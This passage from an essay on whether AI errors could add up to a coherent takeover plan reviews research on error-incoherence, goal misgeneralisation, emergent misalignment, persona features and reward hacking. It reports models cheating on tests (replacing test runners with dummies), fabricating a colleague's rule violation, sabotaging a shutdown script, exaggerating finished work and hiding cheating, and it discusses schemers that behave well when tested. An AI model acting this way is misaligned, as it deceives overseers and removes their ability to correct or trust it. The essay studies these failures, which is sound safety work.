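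The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, as theory predicts, and the bias stayed the same. For example, if bias² is 0.05 and the variance is 0.20, averaging 32 answers cuts the variance to about 0.006 and error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.11. An agent usually can't average its actions in the world this way, because it would have to undo each attempt before making the next.

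The last experiment used small models that the researchers trained themselves, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Each model learned from 20,000 example paths to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. The researchers then let each model take 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points and measured where it ended up. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to carry out a long sequence of steps reliably. However, these models always chose the most probable next digit, so a second run from the same starting point would have ended in the same place. The variance in this experiment therefore reflects differences between starting points and doesn't show how much a model varies when it repeats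 a task.

From these results, *The Hot Mess of AI* predicts that advanced AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In a blog post about the work, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the plant melt down. This example fits the kind of failure Huemer expects, which is dangerous but not part of any plan.

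### A ratio is not a level

Error-incoherence can rise while the systematic part of the error stays the same. If bias² stays at 0.05 and the variance rises from 0.05 to 0.20, error-incoherence goes from 0.5 to 0.8. RobertM, a LessWrong contributor, raised this objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He imagined a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million, and asked why its high error-incoherence should reassure anyone. One of the paper's authors replied that such a model would be much safer, because any wrong goal it pursued would not be consistent across copies or over time. This is a good answer if serious harm takes many runs that agree with one another, but not if a single run is enough.

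RobertM also argued that the results on model size were mixed and, on balance, counted against the claim that larger models are more incoherent. The same author disagreed, citing the survey and the optimiser experiment as well as the language models, but apologised for a hastily written blog post. The revised post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

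A later reanalysis did more damage to the claim about size. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, examined what the multiple-choice formula does when each run gives only a letter, as in the experiments on size. If the most common answer is right, the geometric mean puts almost all the probability on it. Bias then disappears, and every mistake counts as variance, however rare mistakes are. They made up some sets of nine answers to a question with three options and scored them with the original code:

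| How the nine answers fall | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1.000 |
| One right, eight on the same wrong option | 0.125 |
| Four right, three on one wrong option and two on the other | 0.997 |
| Three on each option, as if at random | 0.940 |

So a model that is right eight times out of nine gets a higher score for incoherence than one that answers at random. Over a set of questions, the ratio is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to each question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a weak model answers 100 questions ten times each. It always gives the same wrong answer to 40 of them and gets the other 60 right nine times out of ten. It gives 460 wrong answers, 60 of which differ from its usual answer, so its ratio is 0.13. A stronger model always gives the same wrong answer to five questions, gets 30 right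 nine times out of ten and always gets the other 65 right. It departs from its usual answer 30 times, half as often as the weak model, but it gives only 80 wrong answers, so its ratio is higher, at 0.38.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data: the entropy of the answers (how widely they spread), how often two answers to the same question disagreed, how often an answer differed from the most common one, and how often a model failed a question it usually got right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of the three families. So there is little reason to think larger language models contradict themselves more on a given question.

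The result about length holds up better, because the attempts compared within each question were nearly equal in accuracy. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options in a multiple-choice question, while a long one can support more. The extra scatter would then come from the questions and not from the models. This explanation is plausible for multiple-choice questions but less so for coding, where the same pattern appeared.

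Hägele and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They argued that systems which optimise one fixed quantity have measure zero among all dynamical systems, meaning systems whose state changes over time according to some rule. This is another counting argument, and RobertM answered it with a reply from Claude that systems which produce grammatical English have measure zero too. One of the authors accepted this and added that developers have to work hard for almost every interesting property. But companies already work hard to make agents complete long tasks, so the counting argument is little evidence of what their training will produce.

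### What a comparison between runs can miss

Error-incoherence compares each run with other runs, but doesn't measure whether the actions within one run fit together. For example, an agent might do its job properly in four runs out of five, but in the fifth copy customer records to an outside server, delete the logs and write a reassuring report. The actions in the fifth run work together to steal data and hide the theft. If each run counts as a pass or a failure, the agent's error-incoherence is still 0.8, because it would probably behave well in a fresh run.

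In reply to RobertM, one of the paper's authors conceded that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The author mentioned consistency among the errors within a single run as a separate property that they had not studied. This property matters most for Huemer's argument, since a takeover plan needs steps that fit together, whether or not the next run would produce the same plan.

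The measure may also miss a model that behaves well until conditions change. RobertM complained that the paper leaves out deceptive schemers, the kind of model that Carlsmith examined. A co-author replied that a schemer's failures would count as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody intended. But tests would reveal this only if they included the conditions under which the schemer acts. In other tests it might make no errors. If one run in ten included those conditions, error-incoherence would be 0.9, even though the conditions fully determined what the model did. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) concerns a related problem in models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Common remedies can leave the harmful behaviour in place, hidden until something in the context triggers it.

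Another critic thinks the measure combines three kinds of failure. An agent may lose track of something important that it read thousands of words earlier. It may fail to look for a fact that one question would have revealed. Or it may consider everything relevant and still do the wrong thing, because its training left a gap in its values. The critic proposes repeating the failed runs with the important information placed just before the decision, and then with an explicit prompt to ask for more information. Failures that persisted after both changes would be failures of values. The critic expects these to be rare, and expects lost information to explain most of the randomness in long tasks, but gives no results from such a test. If the critic is right, much of the variance is unrelated to the agent's aims, and the few failures of values would be better evidence about the danger of a takeover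 than the total variance.

Answers can also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with error. A good player of rock-paper-scissors chooses at random on purpose. Graham and colleagues discuss two other causes, ambiguity and indifference. In one experiment, researchers told models to solve a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down, but the models often sabotaged the shutdown script. This resistance largely disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority, so the models may have interpreted an unclear request differently from run to run. In another experiment, researchers made models choose which country's citizens to save, and the answers varied. When a later team offered a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

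### A tendency hidden by noise

A system can have a stable preference even when its choices vary randomly. If a system chooses a harmful option over a harmless one 60% of the time, someone who watches ten runs might see six harmful choices and four harmless ones, and conclude that it has no settled preference. But if the system's decision is the majority choice across 101 independent runs, it will be the harmful option about 98% of the time. With about 10,000 runs, even a 51% preference wins that often. For the same system, the pass-or-fail calculation gives an error-incoherence of 0.4 for a single run and about 0.02 for the majority of 101.

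Developers often combine several of a model's answers to improve accuracy. This helps if the model tends towards the right answer, but if it tends towards a wrong one, combining answers makes that error more consistent. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this effect to find systematic errors. The study gave models many versions of the same mathematical problems with different numbers in them. In three examples, a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of a model's failures. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for instance, made 86% of its mistakes on one problem when the number of cups of water was one. Taking more samples filtered out incidental mistakes and made such patterns clearer. These errors are systematic, but they don't benefit anyone, including the model.

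### Other measurements from 2026

Later studies found both kinds of error. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found 515 combinations of a model and a task in which the same agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others under identical conditions. Lack of ability can't fully explain those failures, since the agent did the same task successfully in other runs. The study attributes many of them to the random choices that a language model makes at every step, which can lead it to use different tools in different runs.

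*Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) tested whether noise could explain inconsistencies in AI models' estimates about census areas. The models' figures for small areas did not add up to their figures for the larger areas containing them, even after the researchers averaged several runs. The researchers then simulated models whose answers added up perfectly apart from the same amount of random variation. With each of the three kinds of noise they tried, the simulated models were less inconsistent than the real ones, so noise alone could not explain the errors. *Latent Coherence* (2026) similarly tests whether wording explains contradictions in judgements of probability, by asking a question in three wordings. If a contradiction keeps the same direction and size in all three, the wording does not cause it.

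The main experiment by Graham and colleagues used newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. They wrote 175 short questions that should leave little room for ambiguity or indifference, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and asked each model every question 20 times. Another model then sorted the answers into positions, where no single agent could sincerely hold two positions at once. The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

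Models that researchers had trained further on narrow sets of bad examples did much worse. One that had learned to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times to describe itself. When asked about goals that its developers had not intended, it claimed in one answer to strive for maximum power and in another to want a better world. It had also become worse at school mathematics, so a loss of ability may explain some of the confusion, but other models in the study contradicted themselves without such a loss.

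Researchers often use models like these as stand-ins for a dangerous AI, but the models' contradictions make it less plausible that they have a stable ambition to rule. The ordinary models were consistent, which makes it harder to assume that scattered answers would stop a capable system from keeping a wrong aim. Twenty answers also reveal little about rare behaviour, because a model that behaves badly in 1% of runs has only about an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 20.

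### The second premise

Huemer's argument needs it to be true that nothing selects errors for fitting together. The random part of the errors in these studies fits that premise well. Agents do fail in ways that a second attempt would not repeat, and the finding that longer tasks make errors more random suggests that such failures will not vanish soon. (Whether an agent with inconsistent aims might still seek power is a separate matter.)

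The premise fits the systematic errors less easily. Something made the models fail repeatedly on the same numbers and give figures that didn't add up, even if the cause had nothing to do with power. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, a model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. The Hot Mess experiments left out the second part, which is an important source of systematic error. The tasks had answer keys and unit tests, so the researchers believe the objectives were close to what people wanted.

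They worry that, where the objective is wrong, this part of the bias would come to dominate as models improve. Suppose a flaw in the objective contributes 0.05 to the error and everything else contributes 0.40. The flaw then accounts for 11% of the total. If each new generation of models halves everything else but leaves the flaw's contribution unchanged, the flaw accounts for 80% of the total after five generations. The total error has fallen by 86%, but most of what remains comes from behaviour that training rewarded.

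## How training gives errors a pattern

Most of the remaining error in that last example came from behaviour that training had rewarded, so it matters which mistakes training tends to produce. If trained systems were equally likely to make every possible mistake, an aim such as ruling humanity would almost never arise. Experiments have found three ways training makes some mistakes much more likely than others. A system may learn a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training, become broadly hostile after training on a narrow set of bad examples, or learn to cheat and then misbehave in other ways.

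### The coin at the end of the level

In the simple video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train agents to play it and rewarded them only for reaching the coin. A program generated the levels, so the agents could not memorise a series of moves, but the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers later moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the monsters and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

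This is goal misgeneralisation: a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. An agent that had lost its skills as well would have died or got stuck. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by comparing two explanations of the path an agent takes. One is that the agent pursues some goal:

p(path) = Σ p(path | goal) × η(goal)

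The sum covers all possible goals, p(path | goal) is the probability that an agent with that goal would take the path, and η(goal) is the goal's prior weight. The other explanation has the same form, but it sums over fixed rules of behaviour that serve no goal. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little reward in the new setting and the first explanation makes its paths more probable on average. (The prior weights are a measure over possibilities, so counting goals cannot supply them.)

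An agent that ignores the coin will still pick it up fairly often, because the coin may lie on its route. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time, and an agent with ordinary training on 100,000 levels did 3.6 percentage points better. That small advantage may just come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The error was systematic, since agents from separate training runs learned the same wrong goal. It also depended heavily on the levels used in training. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did far better if the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could find them anywhere in a level.

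Another of the original experiments used a game in which agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so the surplus keys were useless, but the agents routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

These results support the main reply to Huemer. The agents' jumps and dodges were coordinated toward a goal that nobody had given them, because training had selected moves that worked together. Langosco and colleagues also think the preconditions are common. The training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some other goal must go along with the intended one during training. However, the wrong goals in these games were all close to the intended ones. For example, an agent that has always found coins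 on the right may well learn to run right.

### From insecure code to hostile answers

Language models can also learn behaviour far removed from their training examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models further on about 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes and did not mention them. The models also gave hostile answers in conversations that had nothing to do with programming, including some that recommended enslaving humans. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompt presented as educational. Emergent misalignment is the usual name for broad harmful behaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples.

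Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. For each field, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Copies of GPT-4o trained on the wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while copies trained on the correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. When the training data mixed good and bad examples, 25% bad advice was enough to cause mild misalignment for health, but code needed 75%.

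The effect also occurs in models other than GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful answers to medical, legal and security questions. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another model judge the answers. Depending on the model and the field, between 17% and 35% of the answers were coherent and misaligned. Models trained on good answers in the same fields gave at most one such answer out of 240.

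### Learning to play a character

One explanation is that the bad examples change what sort of character the model plays. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers into features, each of which tends to be active on one recognisable kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked ten that had become more active after the bad training and strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned copies reduced their misalignment. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm.

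*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a more general account. To predict human writing, a language model has to learn to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training refines one of these characters, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. Each training example is then evidence about what the Assistant is like, because some characters are more likely than others to give the answer it contains.

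A made-up calculation shows how strongly this evidence could favor a character that starts out very unlikely. Suppose there is a 98% chance that the Assistant is a careful helper, a 1.9% chance that it is a careless programmer, and a 0.1% chance that it is a malicious one. Suppose also that, given an ordinary request, the helper would write insecure code 1% of the time, the careless programmer 30% of the time, and the malicious one 90% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each character's starting probability by the probability that it would write the code, and rescales the results to add up to one. A single example of insecure code raises the malicious programmer's probability from 0.1% to about 5.5%, and ten independent examples raise it above 99.9%. Real training is messier, since the misaligned models in Vetter's experiment still gave harmless answers most of the time.

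It also explains why the framing of the request matters. If the user asks for insecure code, all three characters will probably write it, so the example gives almost no evidence about which one the Assistant is. Developers can use this by adding a line to the training prompt that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues report that models trained this way on the same insecure code do not become broadly misaligned.

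### The hostile machine in human writing

"I should dominate humanity" is one of a vast number of conclusions a machine could reach. But language models learn from human writing, in which machines that turn on their makers are stock characters. A model that drifts away from its intended character may therefore take on this familiar one quite often.

In one test, Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants. They wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, ending with a mention of its "secret goal", and the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. They think it extremely implausible that the model's later training rewarded an interest in paperclips, and infer that it picked a secret goal that suited an AI in the stories it had read. The researchers had practically asked for a secret goal, so the test doesn't show that the model had one.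 But it suggests that a model's guesses about an AI's secret goal are concentrated on a few famous possibilities.

Vetter and colleagues looked for the source of the features that cause emergent misalignment. They amplified about 30 candidate features in each of their models, and a fifth of them made a previously well-behaved model misaligned. One, normally active on attempts to make a chatbot "evil", produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. Another led a model to declare, "One world, one people, all worshipping me". Most of the effective features concerned the pursuit of power and control, whereas randomly chosen features almost never caused coherent misalignment. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated the effective features, they found many stories about villains and domination.

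Training the models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned, however. The models clearly changed only when the researchers had another language model rewrite the same content as questions and answers. So stories about villains may supply the character, but something else seems necessary before the Assistant starts to play it.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of such writing more directly by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on varying amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave noticeably more, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The study gives the best support for the claim that "dominate humanity" is a more likely error than its share of all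 possible conclusions suggests. It also means developers can make the error less likely by changing the text they train their models on.

### Doubts about the evil character

Bad training makes a model more harmful on some subjects than on others, which should not happen if it simply gave the model an evil character. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 questions that people had put to chatbots. They used the original model's internal representations to measure how far each question was from the bad examples they were about to use in training. After training, the models gave more harmful answers to questions that were closer to those examples. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

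Superficial changes also had large effects. Changing the format of the training examples, for instance by turning medical advice into code with the same content, roughly halved the misalignment on average. Adding a few random characters or word fragments to the end of a question could change the harmfulness of the answers by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale. Li and colleagues also tried to remove misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice. When they suppressed the internal pattern they had found in that model, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead suppressed the pattern they had found in a model trained on insecure code, the medical model's rate rose to 15.3%, so the two kinds of training had not simply produced the same internal change.

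These errors still have a pattern. Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment can be predicted from the training data. But a takeover would require a hostile aim to persist as the work moved from software to money, persuasion and machinery. An aim that fades as tasks become less like the training examples would be a poor basis for such a plan.

Other experiments also suggest that the hostility is shallow. After a model had learned to write insecure code, Wang and colleagues almost eliminated its hostility by training it on 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw a Qwen model recover even faster, after about 40 examples of sound financial advice. Then they noticed that the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they made the lengths similar, they could make the recovered model misaligned again, which they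 had been unable to do before. Their results suggest that both the misalignment and the apparent recovery are fragile.

These tests mostly record what models say. One of the standard questions is what the model would do as ruler of the world, and a paragraph in reply is not a plan. Graham and colleagues also found that such models' answers contradict one another. If the hostile character appeared independently at each step with a probability of 35%, the highest rate in Vetter's experiment, it would appear at twenty steps in a row less than once in a billion attempts. But the steps of a real agent are not independent, because the model reads what it has already written and tends to continue in the same way. Tests in which models can act are therefore more informative than interviews.

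### Cheating that spreads

Reward hacking means scoring well in training by exploiting the way success is measured instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a model that has to make a program pass its tests might make the program exit before any test runs. Developers would consider this trick an error, but it earns the reward, so training makes it more likely.

In a November 2025 study, Anthropic researchers told a model about possible ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through invented documents in its training data, and then trained it on programming tasks from the company's real training process. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) recounts that models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests. They sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share their developers'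 aims, though nobody had trained them on examples of any of this.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the study with open models of up to 120 billion parameters. In one test, Frame Colleague, the model works for a trading firm and learns that the board will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager breaks the rules. The model can fabricate such a violation. One small model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks fabricated one 65% of the time, although its average rate of misbehaviour across all six tests was only 12.8%. Most other runs had lower averages, and the behaviour of GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, hardly changed when it learned about the ways to cheat from its prompt. The models fairly consistently learned to cheat, but wider misbehaviour followed only in some cases.

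Framing a colleague to gain influence is much closer to a step in a takeover than a remark about enslaving people is. But the test supplied both the motive and the opportunity, so the model did not have to find either on its own.

Two studies from later in 2026 reached opposite results. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, which a model could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became clearly more misaligned, unless they were given an inoculation prompt. The researchers then trained other models on 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as useful and acceptable. These models spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debates, but after learning to cheat, they were more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. The models' stated values were therefore a poor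 predictor of how later training would change them.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov let two models, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, discover for themselves how to cheat in a wide range of programming tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it cheated. In some tasks it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated in new settings, but they showed essentially no other misalignment, even when the training prompt called reward hacking evil. Both do become broadly misaligned, however, after training on bad examples.

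Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks rather than a general character. Documents about reward hacking may lead a model to associate it with bad AIs, which could explain why the effect was stronger in the earlier studies. They also say their training may have been too weak or too narrow. OpenAI's results fall in between. Wang and colleagues found that learning to cheat on real programming tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment.

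### Errors that pay

Reward hacking is a problem for Huemer's second premise even if it never spreads, because training selects for errors that earn more reward than honest work. If an error takes several steps to earn reward, training will favour the combinations of steps that succeed.

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) measured how quickly this can happen. Shen trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on a set of tasks. In only a quarter of them, the model could complete the task within the stated rules but would earn a higher reward by breaking them than by any honest strategy. In one such task, the model could get more work done by making more calls to an outside service than it had permission for. After 128 rounds of training, it broke the rules profitably in 97.9% of its attempts at that task when permission was limited.

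A penalty for breaking the rules should make honesty more rewarding than dishonesty if it is larger than the difference between the best dishonest reward and the best honest one. If these are 0.9 and 0.6, for example, the penalty must be above 0.3. In one of Shen's tests, on 32 unfamiliar tasks, training with a penalty raised the share of attempts that finished the work without breaking a rule from 53.1% to 89.1%. The method requires a reliable way to detect violations, which Shen had because the tasks were artificial.

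Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that a model learned to cheat when only 1% of the examples in its earlier training contained cheating. Reinforcement learning then strengthened this habit and spread it to other kinds of task.

Developers now work hard to fix such leaks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that the model's developers made 305 fixes to their training tasks and related software during training. Some tasks had given away the answers, for instance in the version history of the code. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's researchers used a separate AI agent to look for ways to cheat, and repaired the tasks until it could no longer find any. These repairs remove many of the rewards for cheating, but only for tricks that people or their tools can find.

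The experiments on spreading misalignment used older or smaller models than the strongest ones of late 2026, and the strongest models may generalise differently. They are also getting harder to test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second International AI Safety Report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A low rate of misbehaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model may have recognised the test.

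### Amodei's strange beliefs

In "The Adolescence of Technology", a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that training could leave a powerful model with odd beliefs or a disturbed personality. He argues that these could lead to coherent, destructive behaviour even if the model was not seeking power. A model might conclude, for example, that it was inside a video game and had to defeat all the other players. He also suggests that science fiction about AI rebellions could shape what models expect of themselves.

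In Amodei's video game scenario, a model reaches a mistaken conclusion and then acts on it competently. Unlike a wish to rule, the belief about the game is a factual mistake, so the model would keep receiving evidence against it. The model would have to understand the world well enough to defeat humanity, yet never correct one very large misunderstanding of it. That isn't impossible, since people with delusions can plan carefully, but a plan that took months would give the model many chances to notice its mistake. A disturbed personality avoids this difficulty because it doesn't have to conflict with anything the model observes.

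Kahn (2026), in the headline of *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, had reservations but thought it good in many respects for readers who knew the basics and had not considered the subject much. The experiments of Li and colleagues give a more specific reason for doubt. The bad behaviour they measured depended so much on how close a question was to the training data that the researchers warn against treating misaligned models as if they had acquired a whole human personality. Amodei's argument is about far more capable systems, whose personalities might be more stable, but no experiment has shown that a disturbed personality can guide a model through a long and destructive plan.

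### A mixture of habits

The errors in everyday use look different again. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, described his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. The models often exaggerated what they had achieved, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks they quite commonly cheated without making this clear. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a small research project, it often skipped substantial parts, usually the harder ones. If he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. Other AI reviewers sometimes accepted its misleading reports.

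Greenblatt calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and blames it mainly on training that rewarded work for looking good when graders could not easily check it. He thinks much of the behaviour comes from a "kludge of motivations", a mixture of habits that happened to score well. He doesn't think the models have a coherent misaligned goal or deliberately sabotage their work. This is one researcher's impression of two models, and he says his unusually demanding tasks probably made the problems more common. But his account fits the set of tricks that Yudelson and Ivanov found.

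Such habits are systematic errors, but they fall far short of a plan to dominate anyone. They could still hide a more serious problem, because people would rely on these models to check each other's work. For tasks like his, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He expected it to persist where even experts disagree about what good work looks like.

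Companies also prefer training methods whose models behave well in real use. Greenblatt points out that this preference could favour models that have stopped cheating, but it could also favour schemers, which cheat in training and behave well elsewhere because they want power later.

Greenblatt and his colleague Alex Mallen also describe a more direct route to a takeover. If developers reward models for the apparent results of longer and longer projects, the models may learn to care about how their work will look over longer periods, and to tamper with records so that later checks come out well. In the extreme case, a very capable model could take control to make sure nobody ever marked its work down. The model would not need a hostile character, but its mixture of habits would have to become much more like a single long-term goal. Greenblatt does not see such a goal in the models he has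 used.

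## Whether a capable system can have a harmful goal

The main reply to Huemer is that a system can skilfully pursue the wrong goal. This is possible only if capability, goal-directedness and the content of the goal can vary separately. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome and adapts to obstacles. The content of the goal is that outcome, such as checkmate or a warm room.

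A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster than anyone can, but it isn't goal-directed. If its user presses a wrong key, it does nothing to correct the mistake. A thermostat can do far less, yet it keeps returning a room to one temperature, whether the cold comes in through a window or a door. A chess program is both capable and goal-directed within its game, because it finds a new line of attack when its opponent blocks the old one. Programmers can also change the goal and keep the skill. In losing chess, for example, players try to get rid of all their pieces, and the methods that produce strong chess programs can also produce strong programs for this game.

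Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", is an example of a very intelligent person who had harmful aims and planned carefully to achieve them. He reportedly had an IQ of 167, and he killed three people with bombs. Huemer's own post mentions him, but to show that a clever prisoner may still be unable to escape.

### Whether a takeover requires desires

In *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, Huemer argues that it is hard to construct a plausible extinction scenario for a machine that, unlike Kaczynski, has no desires, because the machine would have to follow a narrow path to cause extinction.

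Winning at chess also requires following a narrow path. If a program makes 40 moves and has about 30 legal options each time, it can choose from roughly 10⁵⁹ sequences, very few of which would beat a strong opponent who responds to every threat. AlphaZero finds a winning sequence in game after game, and it doesn't need to feel anything about winning to do so. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is winning, a search looks ahead from the current position, and the program plays the move that comes out best.

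Huemer's thought experiment imagines a person doing a language model's arithmetic by hand. A person could also do AlphaZero's arithmetic this way, without knowing that the numbers stood for chess positions, and the resulting moves would still win. The thought experiment may show something about understanding, but it doesn't show that calculation alone can't steer towards an outcome.

In this debate, a goal need only be a pattern in what a system does. The philosopher Dung relies on a notion of this kind in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, and he thinks it can describe both current systems and more powerful future ones. At least one of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne goes further and takes talk of AI goals quite literally, according to a footnote in their replies to critics of *AI Survival Stories*. They cite an argument by Cappelen and Dever that current language models have beliefs,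 desires and intentions. If that argument is right, existing models already meet Huemer's condition, but even if it is wrong, a machine could still follow a harmful plan in the way that AlphaZero follows a winning one.

Huemer could fairly answer that programmers defined what counts as a win for AlphaZero, and that its goal concerns only the board. A takeover would need a goal about the wider world that nobody had specified. But this objection is about where such a goal would come from, and it doesn't depend on whether machines have feelings.

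### Degrees of goal-directedness

Chess programs are unusually single-minded. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that useful AI systems may be much less so. She compares them with an ideal called a utility maximiser, which gives every outcome a number, U, and always takes the action with the highest expected utility:

Expected utility of an action = Σ p(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

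The sum covers all possible outcomes, and p(outcome | action) is the probability that the action leads to the outcome. Nothing in the physical world can do this calculation in full, so Grace calls every real system that pushes towards a goal a "pseudo-agent" and places them on a rough spectrum. An ordinary thermostat is near one end. A better one might also control the windows. Near the other end would be a system that kept a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, paying for research, influencing the surrounding culture and building a mining empire.

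Grace thinks many useful systems may be near the thermostat's end, and she calls these weak pseudo-agents. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of fixed responses, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably, but it would not look for strange new ways to tidy it, and nothing would push it to become more single-minded. Similarly, a system could make forecasts and strategic plans like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, but never consider manipulating everyone's brains with nanotechnology.

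A weak pseudo-agent with a harmful goal would be much less dangerous than a maximiser with the same goal, because people could often stop it with an obstacle it had no response to. Customers might also prefer weak pseudo-agents to maximisers. Grace points out that employers often want staff who follow rules predictably rather than staff who try to help the company in ways nobody foresaw.

One reply is that weakly goal-directed systems may face pressure to become more strongly goal-directed. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap. It trades a pear for a banana, the banana for an apple and the apple for a pear, which leaves it with a pear again and three pennies poorer. An agent that noticed such losses would have a reason to make its preferences consistent, and consistent preferences are a large part of what makes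 an agent a maximiser.

Grace doubts that such repairs always work. In her example, an agent ranks apples above bananas, bananas level with oranges, oranges above pears, and pears above apples. It notices a conflict between oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. But apples still rank above bananas, which are now level with both oranges and pears, and pears still rank above apples, so the circle remains. She suspects such failures are rarer than successes. More generally, she argues that the pressure has a finite strength, which nobody has measured, and that nobody knows how much goal-directedness a disaster would require.

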